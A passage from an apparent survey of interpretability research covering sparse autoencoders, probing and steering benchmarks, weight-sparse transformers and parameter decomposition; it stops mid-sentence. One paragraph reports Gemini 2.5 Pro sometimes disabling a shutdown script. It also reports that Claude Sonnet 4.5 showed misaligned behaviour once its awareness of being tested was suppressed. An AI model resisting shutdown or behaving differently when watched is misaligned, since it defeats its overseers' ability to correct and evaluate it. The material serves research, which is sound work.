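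The autoencoders did help prepare the data. Their latents showed that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket, and the team removed these differences before the comparison. They note that this slightly favours the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the formatting.

The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. This result alone would not have persuaded them, but they also cited other groups' negative results on steering and on removing knowledge from models, as well as known flaws such as absorption. The few clear successes were in rather contrived settings. Smith and colleagues still recommended autoencoders for exploring unexplained behaviour, but they thought the field had invested too much in them and that future work should study their limitations instead of improving the tradeoff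 between sparsity and reconstruction.

### How much a lost contest proves

Sam Marks, who led the 2024 work on circuits made of autoencoder latents, objected that these experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, not whether the decomposition is good. He argued that even if an autoencoder split activations into human concepts with nothing missing, a sparse probe on its latents might not generalise much better than an ordinary probe. Kantamneni and colleagues concede a similar point. A member of the DeepMind team replied that slightly worse results would have been acceptable, but that a large gap suggests the autoencoder did not find the right concept.

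A reader of the DeepMind report suggested another explanation. The benchmark's creators decide what counts as harmful, and a linear probe trained on their labels is close to the ideal tool for finding their concept of harm. The model may use a slightly different concept, which the autoencoder may have found. One could test this by checking which probe better predicts the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse.

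Synthetic data can help settle part of this dispute because their true features are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes on the 4,096 most common features of their synthetic benchmark. The probes reached an average F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. Autoencoders therefore lose to probes even when the concepts are known to be real features of the data, so a benchmark's choice of concepts cannot fully explain the gap. But the probes were trained on two million labelled activations and tested without a change of distribution, so the result does not rebut Marks's point. The missing experiment would give a sparse probe the true features and test whether it beats an ordinary probe on shifted data.

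For one kind of shift, exact recovery of the features clearly does help. Take again the three features stored as arrows at 120 degrees in a plane, and suppose the training texts contain features 1 and 2 together, or 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. A linear probe for feature 1 can be perfect on these texts, because activations with features 1 and 2 lie between 0 and 120 degrees and those with 2 and 3 lie between 120 and 240. The direction (0.87, 0.5) separates them. Now let a new text contain feature 1 at strength 1 and feature 3 at strength 2. The activation is

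$$d_1+2d_3=(0,\,-1.73)$$

and the probe's reading is −0.87, so it reports that feature 1 is absent. No other linear probe would work for all the combinations. Feature 1 is present over 240 degrees of the plane, while a linear threshold can mark off only half a plane. A latent in an ordinary autoencoder has the same limit, because its encoder also applies a threshold to a linear reading. Sparse coding, which searches separately for each activation for the fewest arrows that add up to it, finds features 1 and 3 at the right strengths.

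*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studies this kind of shift, where known concepts occur in new combinations. In a toy case with the same pairs of features, even autoencoders trained with full supervision failed on the missing pair, while sparse coding recovered every feature. Linear probes also failed on new combinations when there were more features than dimensions. So the success of linear probes on new jailbreaks does not show that they work well on new text in general.

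### Steering, and the problem of labels

Classification only reads activations, but a decomposition might also help people change what a model does. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses on 500 concepts, taken from the published labels of autoencoder latents for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples, half of them containing the concept. The detection test included harder negative examples, which use a word related to the concept in a different sense.

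For steering, they added a multiple of the concept's direction to the model's activations while it answered an ordinary instruction. Another language model rated the answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

$$\frac{3}{1/r_{\text{concept}}+1/r_{\text{instruction}}+1/r_{\text{fluency}}}$$

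Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0, so a method cannot make up for gibberish by mentioning the concept often. The averages over both models were:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| One direction trained for both jobs (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
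| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder latent with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder latent chosen on the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The autoencoders performed much worse than prompting, and also worse than subtracting two averages. The table also shows that a method's performance on one task is a poor guide to its performance on another. The linear probe was among the best detectors, yet it steered worse than the autoencoders. Choosing latents on the training examples raised the autoencoders' detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The detection test is also not very demanding, since counting words scores 0.914.

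Using the autoencoders' own labels can put them at a disadvantage. If a label is wrong, the supervised methods still learn the concept it names, because their training examples come from the label, while the latent responds to something else. Wu and colleagues accept that poor automatic labels explain part of the autoencoders' low score.

Later work improved the choice of latents for steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each latent an output score for how well its effect on the model's predictions matches the words it is expected to promote. Removing latents with low scores improved steering. A latent can be a good detector without having much influence on what the model writes. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that the latents whose activity correlates best with a behaviour are not the best ones for producing it.

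The most direct reply came from Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, who replaced the automatic labels. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions by topic. A latent predicts a tag if it is active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. To match latents to tags they used a version of the F1 score,

$$\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+w\,FP+FN}$$

where $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ count correct predictions, false alarms and misses. The weight $w$ depends on how common the tag is. For a tag on 1% of posts, their settings make each false alarm count about ten times as much as a miss. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with a very low output score, and kept the 50 best matches per forum.

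On several forums, autoencoders with these labels steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA did in AxBench. They nearly matched prompting on the concept rating alone, but prompting still had the better overall score. The experiment also reproduced AxBench's poor result for 100 random latents with the old labels, so the gain probably comes from the new pairs of latents and labels. This is good evidence that AxBench underrated what some latents can do.

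The result is weaker evidence for the claim in the study's title, that autoencoders beat simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA figure from AxBench and did not run LoRA on the new concepts, which seem to be easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. The pipeline also keeps only latents that match a popular topic unusually well. Even under their old labels, these latents steered better than random ones, so the result may not hold for a typical latent. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge gave a concept rating of 0 to some answers that plainly contained the concept, which adds some uncertainty. They describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

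### Proxy tasks and the simplest method

In December 2025 Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind turned the lesson of these tests into a programme called pragmatic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists as one of six research orientations in the field. A project starts from a distant goal, such as detecting that a future model is hiding its intentions. Researchers then choose a proxy task that they can attempt on today's models and that has an objective result. Success on the task must also count as progress towards the goal. In one such task, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is.

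The programme's other rule is to try the simplest method first. Nanda's team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through a list of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added to the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations. Examining activations did help with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's tests found no misaligned behaviour in the model, partly because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from its activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. Directions from autoencoders worked no better for this than an ordinary steering vector.

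Critics of the programme argue that a focus on task scores displaces understanding. Studying a network's internals takes more work than writing a prompt, yet the programme still requires it to perform better. Over time, researchers will keep the methods that raise scores, whether or not they explain anything, and will give little credit to a true finding about how a model works if it has no immediate use. The programme partly addresses this concern, because a proxy task can itself test understanding, as when a researcher derives a surprising prediction from an explanation and checks it. Nanda's team also warn that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only open admissions could do well on a benchmark and miss strategic deception. But these safeguards depend on the choice of task, and researchers have no reason to look for a deeper explanation when a simple prompt can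 solve the task.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares full understanding to a debugger, which can reveal many wrong assumptions at once, and simpler methods to print statements, which each reveal a little. He also expects understanding to carry over better to future systems that differ from current ones. He thinks the ambitious approach already has good measures of progress, such as how much a network's performance drops when its activations are replaced with values predicted from written explanations. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures he can think of, so there is plenty of room to improve.

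A commenter replied that no human could keep every detail of a large model in mind, and that any goal modest enough to be achievable looks much like the pragmatic one. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that each camp gets something important right and misses something. The camps differ less than their slogans imply, since Gao's tests are also scored tasks. The main difference is that he does not require an explanation to outperform a prompt on a practical task.

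### Known and unknown concepts

Nanda's team still valued autoencoders for finding things that nobody had thought to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make this the main point of *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. In the tests where autoencoders did worse than other methods, the researcher chose the concept in advance, for example to detect basketball players or to make the model mention the Golden Gate Bridge. A labelled dataset or a prompt is enough for that. In the successful uses, the researcher used the autoencoder to find out what the concept was. Peng and colleagues do not rule out success with known concepts, but they think the negative results there are weak evidence about how well autoencoders work for discovery.

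One of their examples is finding out what makes news headlines popular. The method trains an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, picks the latents that best predict popularity, and has a language model describe each one, which yields hypotheses such as "headlines about protests get more clicks". It found more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word patterns or direct prompting of a language model, and human raters found them more helpful. In another example, sparse latents showed that a model writing a rhyming couplet represented the final word, "rabbit", before it began the second line. Interventions supported this reading, but the example included no comparison with other methods that might have found the same thing.

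Unreliable latents can also be useful for discovery. If a researcher uses a latent to form the hypothesis that protests attract clicks, they can then mark which headlines mention protests and test the hypothesis without the latent. A latent that misses a third of these headlines can therefore still lead to a sound hypothesis, though it would make a poor classifier. The test needs new data, because if 10,000 latents have nothing to do with popularity, about 500 of them will still pass a 5% significance test by chance. Testing on new data doesn't help with concepts that no latent represents. Dictionaries are incomplete and differ between training runs, so a search can show that a concept matters but not that no others do. For example, an auditor who finds no latent for deception has learned little about whether the model deceives.

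The probing study contains two small tests of the idea. A latent for ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences and judged 25% of the labels wrong. Another latent appeared to separate human from AI-written text, but it fired mainly on punctuation, and the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues later found that logistic regression could also reveal both problems, but by then they knew what to look for and might not have found them without the latents. An ordinary probe also gives only one direction, which may blend several clues that an autoencoder would separate.

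To test the claim properly, someone would have to hide facts in models or datasets and give several teams the same time to find them, some with autoencoders and some with only simpler tools. The score would count correct findings, false alarms and hours of work. If the teams with autoencoders found no more than the others, the case for using autoencoders for discovery would be much weaker. The existing evidence is mixed. Marks reports that in an audit of a model with a hidden goal, a semantic search through the training data was a good baseline. He also doubts that finding surprises is the main benefit of interpretability, and puts it at roughly 35% of the field's expected value. He sees more value in controlling a known concept when no data isolate it, such as removing the influence of gender from a classifier without examples labelled by gender. This use falls between Peng and colleagues'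 two categories. But a simple method that deletes gendered words also did well on Marks's own example.

### A task, a baseline and a distribution

Usefulness is easier to define than a true list of concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison amounts to the quantity

$$\Delta=S_D(\mathcal B\cup\{M\})-S_D(\mathcal B)$$

where $\mathcal B$ is the set of baseline methods, $M$ the new method, and $S_D$ the test score, on data from the distribution $D$, of whichever method the validation data favour. Once someone has fixed the task, the baselines and the distribution, Δ is a number that anybody can measure, and it can come out negative. Few of the other targets proposed for decompositions can fail so plainly.

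A drawback of this approach is that the result depends on the choice of baseline, task and language. A better baseline cut the autoencoders' wins from 19.6% to 8.7%, although the autoencoders themselves had not changed. Because baselines improve over time, a method that is adequate this year may be inadequate next year, even if it describes the network just as well. In AxBench, the linear probe was one of the best methods on one task and one of the worst on another. The "living room" latent worked in English but failed in French.

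Results can differ even between two collections of the same kind of task. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) tested a new autoencoder design on the probing task of SAEBench, a benchmark for autoencoders, and on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 probing datasets. The new design beat the existing autoencoders on SAEBench at both layers and both levels of sparsity, but it was only marginally better on the 113 datasets.

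A low score also doesn't show which part of the method failed. AxBench scored a dictionary together with its labels, and Jørgensen and Hansen got much better steering by choosing the latents and labels differently. A positive Δ doesn't show what the network uses, since a classifier can succeed by reading a clue that the model itself never uses. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers should say exactly which claim their evidence supports. If a probe predicts refusals, the activations contain information about refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the experiment establishes that effect only for the conditions tested. Neither result identifies the mechanism of refusal or shows that the intervention will still work on a new jailbreak. Predicting that would require evidence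 that rules out other explanations of the same score.

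## Late 2025 to 2026: networks trained to have few connections

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are added to a finished network and can misdescribe it, as when a transcoder memorises an input that the layer processes like any other. Another option is to train a network that needs no added part. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, training small language models in which almost all weights are zero. Such a network is already a sparse computational graph, with its own neurons and channels (the entries of the residual stream) as nodes and the few remaining weights as edges.

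In a short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team explains that setting most weights to zero guarantees that most features have no connection to most others, if the network's own neurons and channels are taken as the features. It also rules out interference weights, which cluttered the connections between transcoder latents.

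### Holding most weights at zero

Limiting a network to few weights should also reduce the mixing of concepts. Suppose five neurons depend on whether a string is open. If one channel represents this, they need five weights to read it. If ten channels represent it jointly, they need fifty, which is too many for a network limited to few weights.

After each training update, Gao and colleagues kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Zeroed weights still received updates, so a weight could become nonzero again if one update made it large enough to keep. They began training with all weights in use and usually tightened the limit on nonzero weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The models also kept only a quarter of the activations at each type of node. Most models had eight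 layers, and the researchers trained them all on Python code.

### Finding the circuit for a task

The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do it. Every node $i$ gets a learned number $\tau_i$, and a step function $H$, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise, decides whether the node keeps its activation $x_i$ or stays frozen at its average $\mu_i$ over the training text:

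$$x_i\mapsto H(\tau_i)\,x_i+\big(1-H(\tau_i)\big)\,\mu_i$$

The search minimises the task loss plus a small penalty for each node kept. A step function has no useful slope, so the search uses the slope of a smooth curve to update $\tau_i$. A final step adjusts the number of nodes so that the loss just reaches 0.15, which corresponds to a geometric-mean probability of about 86% for the right answer.

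Gao and colleagues found that circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with similar loss on ordinary code. They measured size by the number of edges, which favours sparse models because ten neurons that read from ten channels have 100 edges in a dense network, however simple their job is. A later replication counted nodes instead and still found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller than on the other tasks.

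To check that the model relies on these circuits, the team froze only each circuit's nodes at their average values and left the rest of the network alone. Performance on the tasks collapsed, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

### How one circuit closes a string

The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 edges. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes it in four steps:

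1. The embedding of the opening token writes to one channel if the quote is single and to another if it is double.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP turn this into two new signals. One is positive for either kind of quote and so detects that a string has opened. The other gives the type, positive for double and negative for single.
3. An attention head in layer 10 carries the type to the end of the string. In such a head, each position has a key and a value, and the position being predicted from has a query. The products of the query with the keys, passed through a softmax, set how much of each value arrives. Here the detector supplies the key and the type supplies the value.
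4. The head's output raises the probability of the matching closing quote.

If the opening quote has a score of 5 and ten other tokens have a score of 0, the quote gets 94% of the attention. With types of +1 and −1, the head outputs +0.94 for a double quote and −0.94 for a single one. The query seems to be the same everywhere. Replacing it with a constant across all the training text raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, while removing it raised the loss by 0.000147.

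The two neurons, the key and the value have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find the circuit without starting from the task. Even in this circuit, only some of the nodes had a single meaning across all the training text.

Their best evidence comes from a harder task, closing a list with one bracket or two depending on whether it sits inside another list. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. If each opening bracket counts as 1, a nested list with two open brackets in 20 tokens averages 0.1, and a flat list of the same length averages 0.05. But a nested list of 100 tokens averages only 0.02, which is lower than the short flat list. The team predicted that long nested lists would cause the model to make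 mistakes, and this happened even with nothing pruned away. Long nested lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. As in the blind test of transcoder latents, this tested the explanation with a prediction that could have failed.

The explanation is less complete for other circuits. The bracket circuit's main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts that the team left out of the explanation have another 1,217. The team interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

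### What sparsity costs

When the total number of weights was fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Adding channels while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both, because each nonzero weight could then go in more places. However, Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than dense models of comparable capability.

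Much of the inefficiency comes from hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks of numbers and about 60 trillion on everything else, and scattered nonzero weights do not form dense blocks. The team expects that weight-sparse networks will never be as efficient as dense ones, which would rule out training a leading model this way. The team also could not keep circuits simple in networks with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still reported this limit in November 2026. *Sparse Transformer*, which makes the neurons' activations sparse instead of the weights, found that making a network moderately wider can offset extreme sparsity.

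### When a small circuit misleads

Pruning searches for any small set of nodes that gets the answers right, which may not be the set the network uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, ran the replication that counted nodes, using two-layer models trained on simple stories. He then gave the pruning method a nonsense task. The circuit had to predict the word after a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods", choosing "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

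On the sensible version, the original model had a head that attended from the last word to the name. The pruned circuit contained no queries or keys, so the head spread its attention evenly over the sentence. The circuit was still accurate because the remaining value nodes were active almost only on names. It was also readable, but it left out the step by which the model finds the name. Some nodes changed their meaning as well. One was positive on male names in the full model and negative on female names in the pruned one.

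Drori's sharpest test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". He pruned on sentences whose two names had opposite genders, so matching the first name's gender and taking the opposite of the second's predicted the pronoun equally well. The full model was also right on 81% of sentences whose names had the same gender, where only the first-name rule works, so it must largely follow the first name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those produced circuits that used only the second-name rule.

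Pruning can make a network appear to use a mechanism that it doesn't. Suppose three nodes push an answer by +3, −3 and +0.1. The network's net push is 0.1, but a circuit that keeps only the first node pushes by 3. One commenter on Drori's post, who works on splitting weights into components, proposed letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to restore. In this example, restoring the −3 node would show that the circuit is fake. Normalisation can mislead in a similar way, because it enlarges the weak signal that remains after pruning. When Drori fixed the normalisation factors at their original values, the circuits grew much larger, but they did not reliably follow the right rule.

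As Drori says, these results are evidence against the pruning method, and they leave open whether sparse training is a good idea. He also set discarded nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using zeros gave smaller circuits in his models. He suspects that averages would have been more faithful, but with them the pronoun task took about 100 nodes.

Gao and colleagues had conceded part of the problem. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaces each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other text, and this was much harder for their early circuits to pass than freezing those nodes at their average. The test also requires nodes with the same claimed meaning to be interchangeable, which was true for only some tasks. Circuit size is easy to measure, but it is the size of the smallest circuit that one search found under one kind of ablation. Alone,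 it doesn't show that the network itself uses the circuit or that anyone understands it. The prediction about long lists was better evidence of understanding than the circuit's size.

### Reading one weight at a time

One can skip pruning and instead study what each nonzero weight does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one MLP weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then read the most affected passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules, each a short Python function that marks the tokens on which the weight should matter.

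Two checks test a rule $f$. Let $\mathrm{CE}_0$ be the intact model's loss and $\Delta$ the rise in loss when the weight is missing everywhere. Recovery restores the weight only where the rule holds, and the inverse check restores it only where the rule does not hold:

$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{\mathrm{CE}_f-\mathrm{CE}_0}{\Delta},\qquad \text{inverse}=1-\frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\neg f}-\mathrm{CE}_0}{\Delta}$$

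Suppose the loss is 2.000 with the weight and 2.010 without it. If restoring the weight only where the rule holds brings the loss to 2.001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else instead brings the loss to 2.008, the inverse is 0.2. A weight passes if recovery is at least 0.75, the inverse is at most 0.25, and the rule covers no more than half of all tokens. The last condition excludes rules that apply to every token.

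One weight in Gao and colleagues' model passed perfectly with the rule that the current token is "import" or "from". A neuron that seemed to detect digits had nine nonzero input weights, and their rules included separate ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

The strictest count re-tested each rule on ten fresh samples of text and kept only weights that passed reliably:

| Model | Passed on one fresh sample | Passed reliably |
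|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model (code) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (stories) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, dense (mixed text) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories, and the gap between them is still about sixfold. This is partly because dense networks spread each job over so many weights that removing one has little effect, which leaves a rule little to explain. A single weight is therefore probably the wrong unit for analyzing a dense network.

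The result for sparse networks is encouraging but partial, since 85% or more of the nonzero weights have no reliable rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim consider their shares of weights with reliable rules a lower bound, because short functions of nearby tokens cannot express an idea such as "this refers to a person". The shares also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same. A rule describes when a weight matters, but not what it computes. Still, this measure, unlike circuit size, can show that a tidy explanation of a weight doesn't hold on new text.

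### From a sparse model to a dense one

Nobody will run a leading model with sparse weights, so the method matters for such models only if studying a sparse network can teach us something about a dense one. Gao and colleagues tried to link the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a pair of maps, called a bridge, before every attention block and every MLP. The encoder $f_i$ maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, using a linear map followed by a step that keeps only the largest values, and the linear decoder $g_i$ maps back.

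Training asks each map to predict the other model's activations. It also runs hybrids, in which one model computes up to some point, a bridge translates, and the other model finishes. The output should match the dense model's output $y^d$. For hybrids that start dense, the penalty is

$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^d,\ S_i(f_i(h^d_i))\big)$$

where $h^d_i$ is the dense activation at point $i$ and $S_i$ stands for all the sparse layers after it. A matching term covers hybrids that start sparse. With $L$ places to switch there are $2^L$ possible mixtures, so training uses only those with a single switch.

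The team then used a bridge to edit the dense model. In a four-layer sparse model, they picked the channel that encodes the quote type and computed how its activation differs between a single-quoted and a double-quoted string. The bridge converted that difference into a change to the dense model's activations. Adding this change steeply raised the dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit, meant to make the model treat "return True" as "while True" and put a colon after it, worked less well.

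These edits are good evidence that the dense model represents the quote type along a direction the sparse channel identifies, and that its later layers read it from there. They are much weaker evidence of how the dense model computes the quote type. The bridges connect the two models before and after each layer but not inside it, so the sparse layer could compute the same activation differently, as a transcoder can. The team calls the work preliminary, and it covers only two hand-picked channels.

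Other comparisons suggest that sparsity does change how a network computes its outputs. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned existing dense models to use as few attention links between tokens as possible without exceeding a set loss. GPT-2 kept only 0.22% of its links while its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50, and OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44%. Circuits for particular tasks needed up to 100 times fewer edges. But on two tasks, the most important heads in the sparse GPT-2 overlapped by only 40 to 50% with those in the original. Individual links overlapped by 5 to 10%, against 2 to 5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues expected this, since they wanted a simpler computation rather than a trimmed copy of the old one. The sparse circuits are therefore inaccurate descriptions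 of much of the original GPT-2's computation.

Even the amount of overlap depends on how it is measured. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse models to predict steps in simple proofs. The lists of the ten most important attention heads in a dense model and in one with 75% of its weights at zero had about eight heads in common. But many heads had tied scores, and ties were broken by head number, which tended to put the same heads on both lists. With random tie-breaking, the lists shared less than one head on average. Overlap between groups of connections was 0.163, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.155 expected by chance. These results don't support the idea that the two models share a circuit, but they don't prove that the models use different algorithms, because separately trained networks can put the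 same step in different places.

Dense models also fail on long lists, which is still the best evidence that studying a sparse circuit can help explain dense models. But this is only one behaviour, and several mechanisms that average over the text would fail in the same way.

### Factoring the weights of an existing model

The gap between two separately trained models would not arise if the sparse connections came from the dense model's own weights. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, published such a method in August 2026. It approximates a weight matrix $W$ by the product of two matrices $A$ and $B$ that are mostly zeros:

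$$\min_{A,B}\ \mathbb{E}_h\lVert hW-hAB\rVert_2^2\qquad\text{with at most } K \text{ nonzero entries in } A \text{ and } B$$

Here $h$ is an input activation from a small sample of text. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. For example, a 4 × 4 block of ones has 16 connections, but a single unit that reads all four inputs and writes to all four outputs reproduces it with 8.

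Yan and colleagues extract a circuit by ranking the units by their effect on a task, keeping the highest-ranked ones, and freezing the others at their averages. They replaced one matrix at a time in GPT-2 small and in Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters. Their circuits needed fewer edges to reach the same performance than circuits built from transcoders or from a method that splits weights into components, and fitting the factors took less than 1% of the data. As with Gao and colleagues' circuits, counting edges favours units that are sparse by design, but Yan and colleagues' circuits generally had fewer units too. Exact factorisations with dense factors needed more edges, so factoring alone does not explain the result.

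The units do not necessarily represent single concepts. Yan and colleagues inspected six units in a circuit for predicting a later year and found that four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to syntax or names. They also warn against treating each unit as independent or monosemantic, because units that feed the same nonlinear function interact.

Replacing every attention and MLP matrix in GPT-2 small at once was harder because the errors added up, and the loss reached 3.90. Yan and colleagues then fine-tuned the nonzero entries without adding any, which brought the loss down to 3.44. A sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 but needed about 140 times as many tokens. In both models, about a third of the weights were nonzero, far more than the one in 1,000 in Gao and colleagues' sparsest networks.

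That fine-tuning trained the factors to predict the next token, not to match GPT-2's outputs or activations, so the finished model may compute some things differently from GPT-2. The loss doesn't show whether it does, because the sparse model trained from scratch has almost the same loss and isn't derived from GPT-2. The single-matrix replacements are safer evidence about the dense model, because they skip the fine-tuning and leave every other weight unchanged.

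## 2025 to 2026: splitting the weights into sparsely used mechanisms

Yan and colleagues limited how many entries of their factors could be nonzero, but they did not require the network to use only a few of the resulting units on any one input. That is the main requirement in parameter decomposition, which aims to write a network's trained weights as a sum of parts, only a few of which the network needs at a time. Each part is a set of weights for the original network, whereas a transcoder replaces a layer with something new.

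Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues published the first version of this approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025). They explain the idea with the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue, where the weights responsible are scattered over several layers. If all the network's weights are listed as one long vector, they argue, some vector in the same space implements the fact. Changing the weights along that vector changes the output on text that draws on the fact, while subtracting the vector leaves the output on any other text unchanged.

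In its current form, the approach asks four things of the parts:

1. They add up to the network's weights.
2. The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
3. One can remove the others on that input, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.
4. Each part is as simple as possible.

The January version lacked the condition about removing parts in any combination, and much of the later work went into enforcing it.

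### Ranking parts by gradient

Braun and colleagues used one loss term for each of their three requirements. Let $\theta^*$ be the network's $N$ weights, $P_c$ the parts, and $f_\theta(x)$ the output on input $x$ of a network with weights $\theta$:

$$\frac1N\Big\lVert\theta^*-\sum_c P_c\Big\rVert_2^2,\qquad D\big(f_{\theta^*}(x),\,f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\big),\qquad \sum_c s_c(x)\sum_{l,m}|\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p$$

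The first term makes the parts add up to the network's weights. For the second, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to the output, then adds up the $k$ highest-scoring parts to get the weights $\kappa(x)$. It trains the network with these weights to give the same output as the full network, where $D$ measures the difference between the two outputs. The third term penalises the complexity of the parts that the method has kept, for which the factor $s_c(x)$ is 1; it is 0 for the rest. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction, and the singular values $\lambda$ are their strengths. With $p$ below 1, the penalty pushes most of these strengths to zero.

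They tested the method on networks small enough that they could predict the mechanisms. One network squeezes five features into two dimensions through a matrix with one column per feature. Only the columns of features that are present matter, so each column should be a part. The method found these columns with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, although the parts were about 11% too short. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix, could not have found all five, since it gives at most as many parts as the matrix's rank, which here is two. In a second network, which computes 100 functions of the form $x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with 50 neurons, the method found a part for each function, but some parts also included a little of another function.

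The method could not scale much further because each part took as much memory as the whole network, and the results depended on a good choice of $k$, which nobody knows in advance for a real model. Gradients are also often a poor guide to which parts of a network affect its output.

### Causal importance

In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the gradients with a definition based on removing parts. They split each weight matrix separately into rank-one parts:

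$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Part $c$ takes the dot product of the incoming activation with $v_c$ and outputs $u_c$ scaled by the result. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can find mechanisms that work on features in superposition.

A part is causally important on an input to the extent that one cannot remove it without changing the output. Its causal importance $g_c(x)$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far one may turn it down. For any number $r_c$ between 0 and 1, the part gets the mask $m_c$, which multiplies it in the sum:

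$$m_c=g_c(x)+\big(1-g_c(x)\big)r_c,\qquad W'(r)=\sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^\top$$

A part with importance 1 always keeps its full strength. One with importance 0 may have any strength from 0 to 1, and one with importance 0.25 never falls below a quarter. The importances are right if

$$f\big(x\mid W'(r)\big)\approx f(x\mid W)\qquad\text{for every } r$$

This is much stricter than switching off all the unneeded parts together. If two parts cancel each other, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as important.

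Nobody can try every $r$, so the method draws one at random at each training step and penalises any change in the output. Small auxiliary networks, trained alongside the parts, predict the importances. They could satisfy the random masks by declaring every part important, so a further penalty pushes the importances down. The main loss is

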